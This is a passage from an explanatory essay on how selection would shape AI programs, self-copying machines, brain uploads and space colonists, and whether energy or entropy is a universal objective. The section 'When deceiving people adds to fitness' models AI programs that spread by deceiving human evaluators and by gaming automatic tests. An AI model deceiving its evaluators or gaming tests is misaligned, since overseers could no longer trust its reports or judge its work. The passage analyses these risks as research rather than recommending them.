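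The guarantee is much stronger if the copies are "locked", meaning they only ever produce further locked copies of themselves. Harris proves that average fitness then converges to the highest reachable value, if that value is finite and every program has some minimum chance of producing a locked copy.

The reason is that locked programs with a fitness near the maximum outgrow all others. With the maximum still at 2 and the minimum chance at 10%, the group of locked programs with a fitness above 1.9 will sooner or later include at least one type, say with a fitness of 1.95, which then multiplies by 1.95 in every generation. Everything outside the group multiplies by at most 1.9. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less cannot multiply faster than that, and unlocked programs with a higher fitness lose at least a tenth of their successors to the group, so they leave at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 successors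 each outside it. The locked group therefore gains on the rest by at least 2.6% per generation and takes over. The same argument works for any threshold below 2, such as 1.999.

This is the closest the model comes to a successor to inclusive fitness, a quantity that selection favours among post-biological agents. But "highest reachable" means reachable from the first program, so a different first program could lead to a different maximum. Locked copies also eventually make up almost the whole population, so nearly all the programs stop designing anything new. People could supply the locked copies themselves by storing every program they run and reserving a tenth of its successors' computing for the stored version.

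A program might also prefer to copy itself. The economist Joshua Gans argues that an AI built to make paperclips may hold back from developing more powerful AI, because it would face the same problem of control that people face with AI and could lose the resources it needs for paperclips. *AI and the paperclip problem*, a LessWrong post, replies that an AI can copy the code that describes its goal, which is much easier than turning human values into code. The post adds that if a successor would make a million times as many paperclips, building it is worthwhile even with a one in a thousand chance that it keeps the goal. If this reply is right, few capable programs will choose to be locked.

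Convergence fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program can then be so fit that its successors vastly outnumber all the older locked copies, even if most of those successors are useless. A large share of the population can have a fitness close to zero generation after generation, while a few extremely fit programs keep pushing the average to new highs.

### When deceiving people adds to fitness

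High fitness is good for people only if they reward what actually helps them. Harris supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts that evolve independently, one from a program's real capability and one from its skill at deceiving evaluators. Under the conditions for convergence, both parts reach their highest values.

Suppose capability can add at most 1.2 to a program's fitness and deception at most 0.5. A fully capable program that gains only 0.1 from deception has a fitness of 1.3, and an equally capable one that gains the full 0.5 has 1.7. After ten generations, the more deceptive program's locked copies have grown about 15 times as much as the other's. The programs do not become less capable in this case, but they would if deception took effort away from real work. If gaining 0.5 from deception lowered the contribution of capability by 0.25, total fitness would still rise from 1.2 to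 1.45, and people would end up with less useful programs that they rated more highly.

Harris suggests allocating computing power to programs by automatic measures, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of by human judgement. Programs would then gain nothing by misleading a person, which removes one reason for deception to spread. They could still exploit flaws in the test, much as people in hospitals and laboratories have gamed measures that became targets.

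A population of programs can also be useful on average and still contain one that causes a disaster. If usefulness depends smoothly on fitness and has a lower limit, average usefulness settles at the level associated with the highest fitness. But if a single bad program can do unlimited harm, such programs remain dangerous even when they make up a vanishing share of the population.

### Machines that make machines

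Ely and Szentes leave out redesign and deception. Their economy has a fixed supply of electricity, which firms use to run machines. The machines can produce either new machines or goods for people, at a rate of one for one. Each round of production uses up the machines, so people can consume only what is left after the economy has replaced the machines.

For illustration, suppose that *M* machines sharing 100 units of electricity produce 400*M*/(*M* + 100) units of output.

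| Machines | Total output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People are best off with 100 machines. Beyond that, each extra machine adds less output than the one unit it takes to replace it. The economy cannot sustain more than 300 machines.

Each machine's software contains a number, *h*. The machine first makes *h* copies of itself, software included, and turns the rest of its output into goods. Firms cannot change *h*, but they decide how much electricity a machine gets and can unplug it. When there are 100 machines and each gets one unit of electricity, a machine with *h* = 1 makes one copy and one unit of goods. If goods, machines and electricity all cost 1 per unit, a firm that runs this machine breaks even, as firms do in a competitive market.

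Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with *h* = 1.1. Each makes 1.1 copies and 0.9 units of goods from one unit of electricity. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium stable if no small group of mutants like this can multiply faster than the existing machines.

### Buyers who can read the software

If buyers can read the software perfectly, machines with different values of *h* can sell at different prices, but that alone does not stop the mutants from spreading. If mutants also sell for 1, a firm earns 1.1 from the copies and 0.9 from the goods, the same total as before. It has no reason to give a mutant less electricity, and the number of mutants grows by 10% per generation.

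The mutants die out if their price is zero. A firm that runs one then earns 0.9 from the goods and pays 1 for electricity, so it loses 0.1. No other amount of electricity would cover its cost, so the firm leaves the machine unplugged and the machine makes no copies. Mutants with *h* below 1 die out at any price, because they do not replace themselves.

Ely and Szentes therefore prove that the efficient outcome can be stable when software is transparent, but not that a market will arrive at the prices that make it stable. In the example, either price for the mutants can sustain itself, because a machine that makes extra machines is worth buying at 1 as long as buyers expect its copies to sell for 1.

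### Buyers who cannot

If nobody can read the software, every machine sells at the same price and gets the same amount of electricity. The mutants make 1.1 copies for every 1 the others make, so the efficient outcome is unstable.

The only stable outcome is the last row of the table. There are 300 machines, each with software that turns all its output into copies. Each machine gets a third of a unit of electricity and produces one unit of output, which replaces it. Machines and electricity have a price of zero, and people have nothing to consume. A mutant cannot invade by making more copies, because one copy uses up a machine's whole output. Mutants that each made half a copy and half a unit of goods would halve in number every generation, however much people needed the goods.

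Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* describes a similar outcome without the mathematics. One company makes mining robots from steel, and another uses the robots to produce steel. The two could keep trading and growing with no human customers. Its author says he doesn't understand the real economy well enough to know whether it could form such a loop.

Ely and Szentes's main result concerns buyers who know something about the machines, but not everything. Before buying a machine, a firm sees a noisy reading of how many copies its parent made. All machines in the efficient outcome make exactly one copy, so if the error is never more than 0.1, a reading above 1.1 must come from a mutant. Suppose buyers destroy all the copies of any machine with such a reading. A machine that makes *h* copies then multiplies by at least

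*h* × (probability that its reading is no higher than 1.1)

If small errors are common and errors close to 0.1 are very rare, a slight excess almost never produces an impossible reading. The figures below assume a triangular distribution of errors, which falls in a straight line from its peak at zero to nothing at ±0.1.

| Copies made | Chance of an impossible reading | Growth factor per generation |
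|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.00095 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |

A mutant that makes 5% too many copies dies out, but one that makes 1% too many spreads. When the excess is ten times smaller, the chance of an impossible reading is a hundred times smaller, so there is always some excess small enough for the mutant to spread. Better readings reduce this excess but don't eliminate it. Ely and Szentes conclude that if the readings are even slightly imperfect, the only stable outcome is one with no human consumption.

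Boudry and Friederich doubted that a market, even a ruthless one, would favour selfish machines if people with foresight did the selecting. In this model, people choose which machines to buy and run. They have no use for the mutants, but they cannot select against a difference they do not see.

### How much the result depends on the assumptions

The words "however slight" depend on Ely and Szentes's assumption that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero at the edge of its range. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that made 1% too many copies would produce an impossible reading 5% of the time. If buyers destroyed the machines they caught, this mutant would multiply by 1.01 × 0.95 ≈ 0.96 and die out, as would every other mutant that made too many copies.

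The result also doesn't show how quickly the mutants would spread. With the triangular errors, the fastest mutants gain about 0.5% per generation. Starting from one machine in a million, they would need about 2,800 generations to become as common as the efficient machines, or about 276,000 if readings were ten times more accurate. With that much time, buyers could do things the model leaves out, such as averaging the recorded readings of a machine's ancestors, which would expose even a small excess. They might also become suspicious of readings near 1.1. In the model, they don't expect mutants, so they treat any possible reading as proof of an efficient machine.

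The outcome with no consumption depends on electricity being free. In the model it is free because it has no use except running machines, so firms can keep running machines that earn them nothing. If people also wanted electricity to heat their homes, it would have a price, and firms would unplug machines that made only machines. The mutants could still destabilise the efficient outcome, but the economy would have to end up at an outcome other than zero consumption. Ely and Szentes prove which equilibria small groups of mutants can invade, but do not trace how an economy would move from one equilibrium to another.

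*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, welcomed an earlier draft for finally putting some of these fears into a model, and suggested changes to the model. One was to drop the assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling both machines and electricity doubles output. Rising costs could then make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. However, the fixed supply of electricity already limits their total number, and mutants need only outgrow the other machines, so rising costs would have to slow the mutants more than the others to stop them.

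Marginal Revolution also suggested a wider choice of contracts between people and machines, since the only human strategy in the draft seemed to be destroying any mutant that people detected. Such contracts would require machines with preferences, but in the January 2024 version a machine is still just hardware with a value of *h*. Another suggestion was to consider mutants that reproduce at the expense of other machines instead of people. If machines and people needed different inputs, for example, the machines might compete mainly with each other and leave more for human consumption.

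### Two objectives compared

Both models count descendants, but they differ in who decides what makes a program or machine multiply.

| | Harris | Ely and Szentes |
|---|---|---|
| What selection favours | Long-run growth of a program's lineage | The number of copies that a machine and its descendants make |
| Who sets this | People, by allotting computing, and programs, by designing successors | Nobody deliberately; it follows from how much electricity firms supply at market prices |
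| What descendants are like | Possibly nothing like their parents | Exact copies, apart from rare errors |
| What the main result needs | Locked copies and an upper limit on fitness | Errors in copying too small for buyers to notice reliably |

Ely and Szentes's machines all behave like locked copies, so a strain's present growth and its lineage exponent are the same as long as the market treats each generation alike. Yet their average fitness does not rise as Harris's theorem would suggest. Each machine makes one copy on average, both in the efficient outcome and in the one with no consumption. The number of machines grows instead, from 100 to 300 in the example. In Harris's model a program's fitness is fixed, whereas a machine's fitness in the market depends on how many others share the electricity.

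The market also shows the limits of Harris's advice to replace human judgement with automatic measures. Profit is an impersonal measure and none of the machines deceives anyone, but the mutants still spread because the small difference in their software does not show up in profit. Harris's model could miss similar effects because it does not let programs communicate, form coalitions, merge their code or change their designs in response to competitors or people.

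Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Harris's model is a breeder scenario. Ely and Szentes's market is harder to classify, because people control the electricity that every machine needs, but nobody chose copying as the criterion.

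Researchers disagree about how close real AI systems are to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry thinks Müller and his colleagues overstate how close they are. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and his colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is useful but hard to apply until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Following Harris's model, researchers could measure how much computing each AI system receives now and how much its successors receive over several generations. In Ely and Szentes's model, the warning sign would be a growing share of output going into making more machines.

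## What values selection would favour among uploads and space settlers

The machines in both models have no values beyond a number in their software. Uploads, as copies of human brains, would start with human values. Nobody can make an upload yet, so there are only arguments about what selection would do to those values.

### Values out of equilibrium

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that human values are in "evolutionary disequilibrium", because they do not lead people to have as many descendants as present conditions allow. He expects that selection would eventually close this gap if technology and society stopped changing. People might come to want descendants directly, develop an instinctive dislike of birth control, or adopt a culture that forbids it.

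Average incomes have risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. Bostrom attributes this partly to people wanting fewer children than they could have, and partly to slow human reproduction. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to mature. A copy of an upload would be an adult as soon as it started running, so an upload population could double in days.

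Even one upload that wanted many copies of itself could then bring down everyone's income. Suppose a million uploads each earn 16 times what it costs to run them, and their total income is fixed. One of them wants as many copies of itself as possible, its copies want the same, and their number doubles every day. After 24 days there are about 17 million copies, and the average income no longer covers the cost of running an upload. Doubling the total income would delay this by only a day.

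Bostrom concludes that incomes would fall to near subsistence unless society limited the copying of uploads. At that income, an upload that spent time or computing power on unpaid activities might be unable to pay for its hardware.

### Work without consciousness or enjoyment

Bostrom describes two ways in which this pressure could destroy what people value. In one, uploads start to outsource tasks they used to do themselves to specialised software. An upload might buy one module to do arithmetic, another to put its thoughts into words, and eventually another to make its decisions. Uploads that keep doing these things themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. The economy may end up consisting of highly intelligent systems, none of which is conscious.

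This scenario assumes that separate modules work better than whole minds and that the systems built from them would not be conscious. Bostrom admits that modules might work well together only if someone tailored them to each other, in which case the most efficient unit could still resemble a human mind. On consciousness, he points out that people don't usually think a company has feelings beyond those of its staff. He sees no good reason to be confident that this outcome won't happen, though he does not predict it.

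In the other scenario, workers remain conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work. People enjoy jokes, games, art and friendship because enjoying them was adaptive in the past, and it may not be adaptive among uploads. However, Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition might make digital minds more focused, more afraid of failing or happier in their work. Selection would favour whichever trait produced the most output, and nobody knows whether that would be fear or happiness.

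The rise of farming may be a precedent for competition spreading a way of life that few people would have chosen. Early farmers ate worse and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. But their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. According to Assadi, hunter-gatherers gradually had to move away, die or take up farming.

Uploads that kept their hobbies could survive but become a small minority. Suppose 1,000 of them increase by 1% a year, while 1,000 uploads that only work increase by 2%. After 500 years, there would be about 145,000 uploads with hobbies, but they would make up only 0.7% of the population. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the uploads that only work would be using resources that could have supported better lives.

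Art and play might survive as displays of ability that are hard to fake. A peacock's tail shows that he is healthy because a weak bird could not sustain one, and people may write poetry or give parties for similar reasons. Bostrom doubts that this role would preserve art and play. Many displays evolved to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates to reproduce. An upload could also prove its abilities more easily by letting an auditor inspect its software, much as banks now check a borrower's accounts instead of judging him by his watch. Some displays also have little value in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

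The argument about auditing seems the strongest, since an auditor could run any number of tests on an upload's software. But it only works for qualities that tests can reveal. Ely and Szentes's buyers could not detect small differences between machines, and where inspection fails, displays that use up resources may still be useful.

### Descendants who want descendants

Hanson makes a more definite prediction than Bostrom. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he argues that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply want more descendants. His argument has five premises:

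1. Selection favours creatures that do whatever leads to the most descendants in the long run.
2. If we can describe a creature's choices as the result of its beliefs and values, selection favours roughly the choices it would make if its beliefs were accurate and it wanted more descendants than its rivals. This applies only in the environments where selection took place.
3. Humans can think abstractly about their values, but they still act on a jumble of habits and desires that they poorly understand.
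4. In varied and changing environments, creatures that know they want descendants are better at working out how to have them.
5. Selection continues for long enough.

Hanson thinks this applies to artificial descendants too, whatever society they live in. For example, if a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who gained influence over it, but they would want that influence as a means to having descendants.

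The premise about explicit desires is crucial because the others allow any mixture of desires that leads to the same behaviour, such as the mixture in Rayo and Robson's model. This premise is more plausible for uploads than for animals, because uploads' surroundings could change quickly and someone could edit a new goal into their software without waiting for the right mutations.

But uploads might be able to read one another's goals, and wanting only descendants can then be a disadvantage, as it was for the hunter whom nobody trusted. Hanson expects that descendants who live among mobs that punish deviance will learn to please the mob in order to reproduce. That works if the mob judges only what they do, but a mob that can inspect their minds and shuns anyone who cares only about descendants will favour those who value its norms for their own sake. Hanson later added that there may be many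 equilibria, including some in which maximising reproduction also serves other values, but he thinks these may be hard to maintain.

He also warns against assuming that selection favours a habit because it is becoming more common. His example is someone whose actions lead more people to use the colour purple. Suppose 1,000 enthusiasts each persuade ten neighbours per generation to paint their houses purple, and the paint lasts two generations. This leaves the enthusiasts less time for children or for recruiting other enthusiasts, so their own numbers fall by 20% per generation.

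| Generation | Enthusiasts | Purple houses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 800 | 18,000 |
| 3 | 640 | 14,400 |
| 4 | 512 | 11,520 |

Purple spreads at first, then declines with the people who promote it. It would last only if it helped reproduce the whole package of traits that spreads it, for instance by turning neighbours into enthusiasts. The small-family norm in the village school also depended on a steady supply of teachers willing to promote it. Hanson applies this to altruism too. Building a useful bridge helps civilisation now, but if it leaves the builder's traits with fewer successors, fewer people will build bridges later.

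### Why uploads might help their copies

Selection could favour uploads that make large sacrifices for their own copies. A new copy of an upload called Ann carries all of Ann's traits. If only one upload in a thousand is a copy of Ann, a random upload has almost no chance of carrying the traits that set her apart. Relatedness between her copies is therefore close to 1, compared with 1/2 for full siblings. By Hamilton's rule, selection then favours almost any help that gives the recipient more than the helper loses.

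This advantage disappears once everyone is a copy of Ann. Suppose each upload would normally leave one copy per round, but each copy of Ann gives up 0.1 copies to let another copy of Ann leave 0.3 more. Ann's copies then leave 1.2 copies each on average. If they start a round as half of all uploads, they end it as 54.5%, and if they start at 90%, they end at 91.5%. At 100%, the help still adds as many copies as before, but their share can't grow because everyone already has the trait.

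New differences between the copies could then undo their generosity. Suppose one copy's software changes so that it accepts help but never gives any, and the others cannot tell. This selfish copy is as likely as any other to have a helpful partner, so relatedness for this trait is zero, even though the uploads share nearly all their software. Selfish copies multiply by 1.3 per round and the others by 1.2. Starting from one in a million, selfish copies would make up half the population after about 170 rounds. Generosity could last if uploads helped only very recent copies of themselves, or if they stopped differences from building up.

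### Superorganisms

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a way to prevent such differences in values. A superorganism, in Shulman's sense, is a group of related uploads willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The group tests one upload thoroughly, saves it in a trusted state and copies all its workers from that version. Each worker accepts deletion after a short time, before its values can change.

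This would also make the group more productive. It could save a rested, focused upload, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase output several-fold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also test teaching methods or software changes on millions of copies, keep the best and delete the rest.

Some people might already accept such a life. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if her body is destroyed and an exact copy appears elsewhere. Others, knowing that other copies would carry on their projects, might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country.

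Even someone who cared only about her own future copies would have a reason to make them unselfish. If Ann makes two copies and cares about them equally, she will want each to give up 1 unit of benefit when doing so gives the other 2. A copy that cared only about itself would refuse. Ann therefore does best by making copies that care about each other as much as themselves. She could try to shape what her copies want, unlike parents in the Tibetan villages, who could send a son to the monastery but could not choose his desires.

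In a competitive market, people would keep adding uploads until wages only just covered the cost of hardware. Suppose an upload's hardware costs 100 a day and an ordinary upload earns 100, while a member of a superorganism earns 120. The superorganism can offer 110 for the hardware, and the ordinary uploads can no longer afford to run. Shulman expects competition between countries to have a similar effect, and thinks superorganisms would tend to become dominant unless a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, prevented it.

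In a reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that the benefits of sharing values on such a scale would outweigh the drawbacks. Cells in a body and workers in a firm may serve common aims, but species and nations do so far less well. Copies that learn different jobs also change in different ways, and what they learn may be hard to merge. If a group keeps returning to one saved version, that version may be worse at each job than a specialist.

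Hanson thinks property rights and contracts could provide most of the same gains. An upload could agree, before it was created, that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He accepts that copies of one highly trained worker could coordinate more easily, but he sees no reason for such groups to grow to the size of a civilisation.

On both Shulman's and Hanson's accounts, selection would favour uploads that accept deletion calmly, because a strong wish to go on living would be a disadvantage to an upload competing for work. Shulman expects uploads to accept deletion out of loyalty to the group, while Hanson expects them to accept it as part of the deal. They disagree mainly about scale, as Hanson expects weaker selection for this acceptance than a superorganism would need.

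### The edge of a wave of settlement

Selection might be even stronger among space settlers who race to reach new stars. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who land at an "oasis", such as a star, use its resources to build a colony, and send out ships called seeds to settle more oases. The first to reach an oasis owns it. Hanson assumes that the colonists have a variety of values, that nobody controls them all, and that the race has lasted long enough for the fastest strategy to dominate the frontier.

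Let *x* be the distance a seed travels and *T* the time from one landing to the next, including the years a colony spends growing. If a colony launches *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the trip, *N*/*A* seeds arrive on average. Colonists at the front maximise their average speed, *x*/*T*, while keeping *N*/*A* at least 1. If more than one seed arrived on average, they could use the surplus to go faster, by leaving sooner or flying further, so exactly one seed per colony survives on average at the front.

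For example, suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of them fail every 10 light-years.

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Light-years flown, if one seed survives | Years per generation | Average speed, as a fraction of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 30 | 160 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 1,024 | 100 | 400 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 4,096 | 120 | 640 | 0.19 |

After 10,000 years, colonists who wait 200 years before leaving are about 600 light-years ahead of the others. Leaving earlier gives up a period of rapid growth, while waiting longer adds few seeds. Hanson shows more generally that if seeds fail at a constant rate, colonists at the front launch them only after their colony's growth has begun to slow.

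The colonists modelled in Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) are also extremely patient. They value a later return as much as an earlier one, as long as it comes far enough out to keep up with the colonization wave. They would spend little on luxuries and would not care what happened to an oasis after their seeds had left. Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

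Selection against small luxuries would still be weak. If a colony in the example spent half its resources on concerts, it could launch 512 seeds, which would fly 90 light-years. After 10,000 years, its descendants would be about 130 light-years behind the leaders. If it spent a thousandth of its resources on concerts, they would be less than a fifth of a light-year behind.

If a few colonists stay behind after the front has passed, they can develop their oasis and resettle abandoned ones nearby. In the 2008 version, Hanson assumes that defending an oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering one, so they could hold their territory for a long time. Their values could be almost anything, because selection at the front acts only weakly on who stays. Most settled space would eventually be far behind the front, so people whose values selection had hardly affected could hold most of it.

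### Expanding first and spending later

Carl Shulman and the AI researcher Paul Christiano have each argued that selection need not favour agents that value expansion for its own sake. If two civilisations start to settle space at the same time, one that wants to fill the universe with happy people can expand as fast as one that wants only to expand. It can create the happy people once there is nowhere new to settle.

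Until then, the two behave almost identically. A seed would already need a huge amount of information to navigate and build a colony, and instructions about what to do later might add one part in a billion to that. Shulman suggests this might slow the seeds by only one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, much less than the differences that chance would cause.

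Christiano thinks selection has not worked this way among animals because they do not reason back from a distant goal to what they should do now. People can plan further ahead, but cannot reliably pass on their aims to their children. If agents could do both, he expects selection to favour the patient ones, whatever they ultimately wanted.

This weakens Hanson's case for an explicit desire for descendants. He may be right that agents with a clear long-term goal do better than agents with a jumble of desires, but the goal could be happy people, great art or vast numbers of paperclips. Each of these requires resources, which gives the agent a reason to expand. Selection would still work against agents that wanted to enjoy themselves now, such as an upload that insisted on dancing every day, but it might not work against an upload that wanted there to be dancing in a billion years.

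The argument fails if holding the aim slows a group's growth at every step. The table shows how large such a group would be relative to an otherwise identical rival whose growth is not slowed.

| Cost per generation | After 10 generations | After 1,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.004% | Practically nothing |
| 0.1% | 99% | 37% | Practically nothing |
| One part in a million | Over 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

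Moral limits are more likely than aims for the distant future to put their holders at a competitive disadvantage. If unconscious modules work better than conscious minds, someone who wants as many happy people as possible can use the modules now and create the people later. But someone who refuses to create miserable workers, or to delete workers against their will, is at a disadvantage in every generation. Selection could therefore remove scruples about methods even if it favoured no final aim over another.

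Changes of mind can have the same effect. If one in a thousand descendants in each generation came to want only expansion, and none changed back, 37% of the lineage would hold the original aim after 1,000 generations. Uploads could check every copy against the original, but Bostrom points out that learning, new abilities and new combinations of modules could still change what the copies want.

The effect of selection depends heavily on the number of generations. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that Hanson's model has short journeys and many generations, which gives selection more opportunity to act. The settlers in the example travel 100 light-years at a time and would need about 1,000 generations to cross a galaxy the size of ours. Over five billion light-years, those who spent a thousandth of their resources on concerts would fall about 350,000 light-years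 behind. By contrast, *Relativistic Colonization* describes an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that a single solar system could send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. If so, selection would have only a few generations to act.

The race also has to end before the resources run out. Shulman points out that the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach, so settlers would eventually have nowhere new to go. Until then, each side might have to use up resources to keep pace with the other, though it would have less reason to as unclaimed space ran out. If conquest were easier than defence, the civilisation that wanted happy people might have to keep devoting resources to weapons indefinitely.

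Even if selection were neutral, it would only preserve the initial share of each aim. If all settlers were equally patient and capable, the 1% who held a particular aim would end up with about 1% of the resources, and fanatics would keep their share too. People who care about the distant future may also hesitate to do anything irreversible while they are unsure what is good. If they deliberated for 1,000 years while their rivals expanded at a quarter of the speed of light, they would start 250 light-years behind.

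## Whether energy use, entropy or persistence is a universal objective

A patient civilisation that controlled everything within its reach might save its resources for a very long time. It would have no rivals and perhaps no descendants, so an objective that counts copies would hardly apply to it. Some scientists have proposed quantities that evolution should increase whether or not anything reproduces. These would be objectives only in the statistical sense, but if one of them were universal, it should help us predict whether a civilisation will use its energy now or store it for the far future.

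### Why a civilisation might wait

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that we see no aliens because they are waiting for the universe to cool. Erasing one bit of information gives off at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Computers can in principle do most calculations without erasing anything, but they have to erase bits to correct errors.

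Space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and at that temperature one joule of energy can erase at most 3.5 × 10²² bits. In about 1.4 trillion years, space will approach its final temperature, and a joule will erase about 10³⁰ times as many. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would therefore save its energy until then, if it could settle its internal disagreements and keep others out.

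Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a computer doesn't have to release its heat into space. It can run on the temperature difference between two objects and put the heat into the colder one. The number of bits it can erase this way depends on how far the objects are from equilibrium, and does not grow as space cools. Waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up all such differences.

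A civilisation might still save for other reasons, such as making its resources last. Nothing in physics prevents this, so it remains a fair test.

### Capturing more energy

In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), the American biophysicist Alfred Lotka argued that selection favours organisms that capture more energy and use it to preserve their species. If some sunlight is going unused, a plant that can use it will spread, and more energy will flow through living things. Lotka concluded that selection tends to make this flow as large as the constraints allow. *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* (2023) describes how Howard Odum and Richard Pinkerton developed this idea into the "maximum power principle", where power means energy per unit of time.

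Lotka illustrated the idea with American farming, which then fed about 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested them twice a year, the same fields could feed 210 million without holding more crops at any one time.

Bettencourt, in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, thinks the maximum power principle must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Gianinetti (2026), in *A Reappraisal of the Principle of Maximum Power*, calls its simplest form a truism. Other things being equal, the microbe that grows fastest will take over a dish of nutrients, but it is less obvious what happens once the dish is full.

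Suppose one alga doubles every day when a nutrient is plentiful but needs a concentration of 5 units to keep its numbers steady. Another takes two days to double but needs only 2 units. The first spreads faster initially, but once the two have brought the concentration down to 3, it declines while the second keeps growing. Under what ecologists call the R\* rule, the species that can survive on the least of a scarce resource excludes the others. Many experiments on microbes support the rule, and *Resource use patterns predict long-term outcomes* (2007) found the same result in six pairs of plant species over 11 years.

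*The R\*, rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem* (Ju and DeAngelis, 2008) simulates competition among trees that can put energy into leaves, roots or wood. The winners were neither the trees that captured the most energy nor those that left the least nutrient for others.

Lotka partly foresaw the problem. He wrote that the most economical organism has the advantage when energy is limited, and that selection increases the total energy flow only while some energy is unused. He admitted that he had not worked out what "compatible with the constraints" meant.

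That gap matters for the civilisation that saves its energy. Lotka's principle predicts that anyone who can tap the unused store will multiply. But if the civilisation can guard the store, its defences are one of the constraints on energy flow, and the maximum flow they allow may be close to zero. The principle is then compatible with both using the energy and saving it.

More specific versions do give an answer, but their answers differ. Gianinetti argues that systems that use energy quickly win only for a time, and that systems that accumulate it in a stable form, as forests do in wood, dominate in the long run. The saving civilisation might do well by that standard. Van Valen, in *Energy and Evolution*, proposes that selection maximises the energy spent on growth and reproduction, and this civilisation could spend none on either.

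### Producing entropy as fast as possible

The energy that organisms use ends up as heat, so some researchers look for a universal objective in entropy instead. Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become unavailable for work. According to *What did Lotka really say?*, Lotka's principle is equivalent to this view only under strict extra conditions.

*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin, 2026) tests the claim that systems far from equilibrium take whichever available path produces entropy fastest. The researchers put silver particles in alcohol and applied a high voltage. The particles formed chains that conducted electricity and gave off heat. When the researchers connected two vials side by side, usually only one developed a good chain, because that chain lowered the voltage across both. The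 chains competed for voltage even though the particles did not reproduce.

The experiment also shows why it matters which system's entropy one counts. The circuit has a fixed resistor between the power source and the vials. Suppose there is one vial, a 100-volt source and a 100-ohm resistor. As the chain grows, the vial's resistance falls.

| Resistance of the vial | Voltage across the vial | Heat produced in the vial | Heat produced in the whole circuit |
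|---|---|---|---|
| 900 ohms | 90 V | 9 W | 10 W |
| 100 ohms | 50 V | 25 W | 50 W |
| 10 ohms | 9 V | 8 W | 91 W |

At a constant temperature, entropy production is proportional to heat. From the second-to-last row to the last, entropy production falls in the vial but rises in the circuit as a whole. An organism or civilisation that followed the same pattern would not be maximising its own entropy production.

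Han and colleagues acknowledge that the field is heavily debated, partly because researchers often fail to specify which entropy they mean. They also suggest that the law may drive civilisations to use more and more energy. Two vials of silver particles are weak evidence for this, because the particles could not store energy for later use.

The civilisation that saves its energy produces little entropy now, which seems to violate the law, but it could produce far more in total by releasing that energy into a much colder universe. This is because the entropy that heat adds to its surroundings equals the heat divided by their temperature. Maximising the present rate of entropy production would therefore require the opposite choice from maximising the eventual total.

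### Matter that adapts to its energy source

The physicist Jeremy England proposed a mechanism he calls dissipative adaptation, in which light, vibration or another outside energy source pushes particles over energy barriers. If the particles absorb energy, rearrange and then lose the energy as heat, they may not have enough left to return to their earlier arrangement. Matter can therefore accumulate in arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating energy from that source. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), from England's group, stresses that this requires no copying or heredity.

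*Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) gives the underlying formula:

probability of a path / probability of its reversal = *e*<sup>*Q*/*kT*</sup>

*Q* is the heat that the particles give off along the path. If *Q* is 3*kT*, the path is about 20 times as likely as its reversal, and if *Q* is 10*kT*, about 22,000 times as likely. A calculation in *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) extended the idea to a simple quantum system, in which the best-adapted state was the one that had absorbed the most energy as work while forming.

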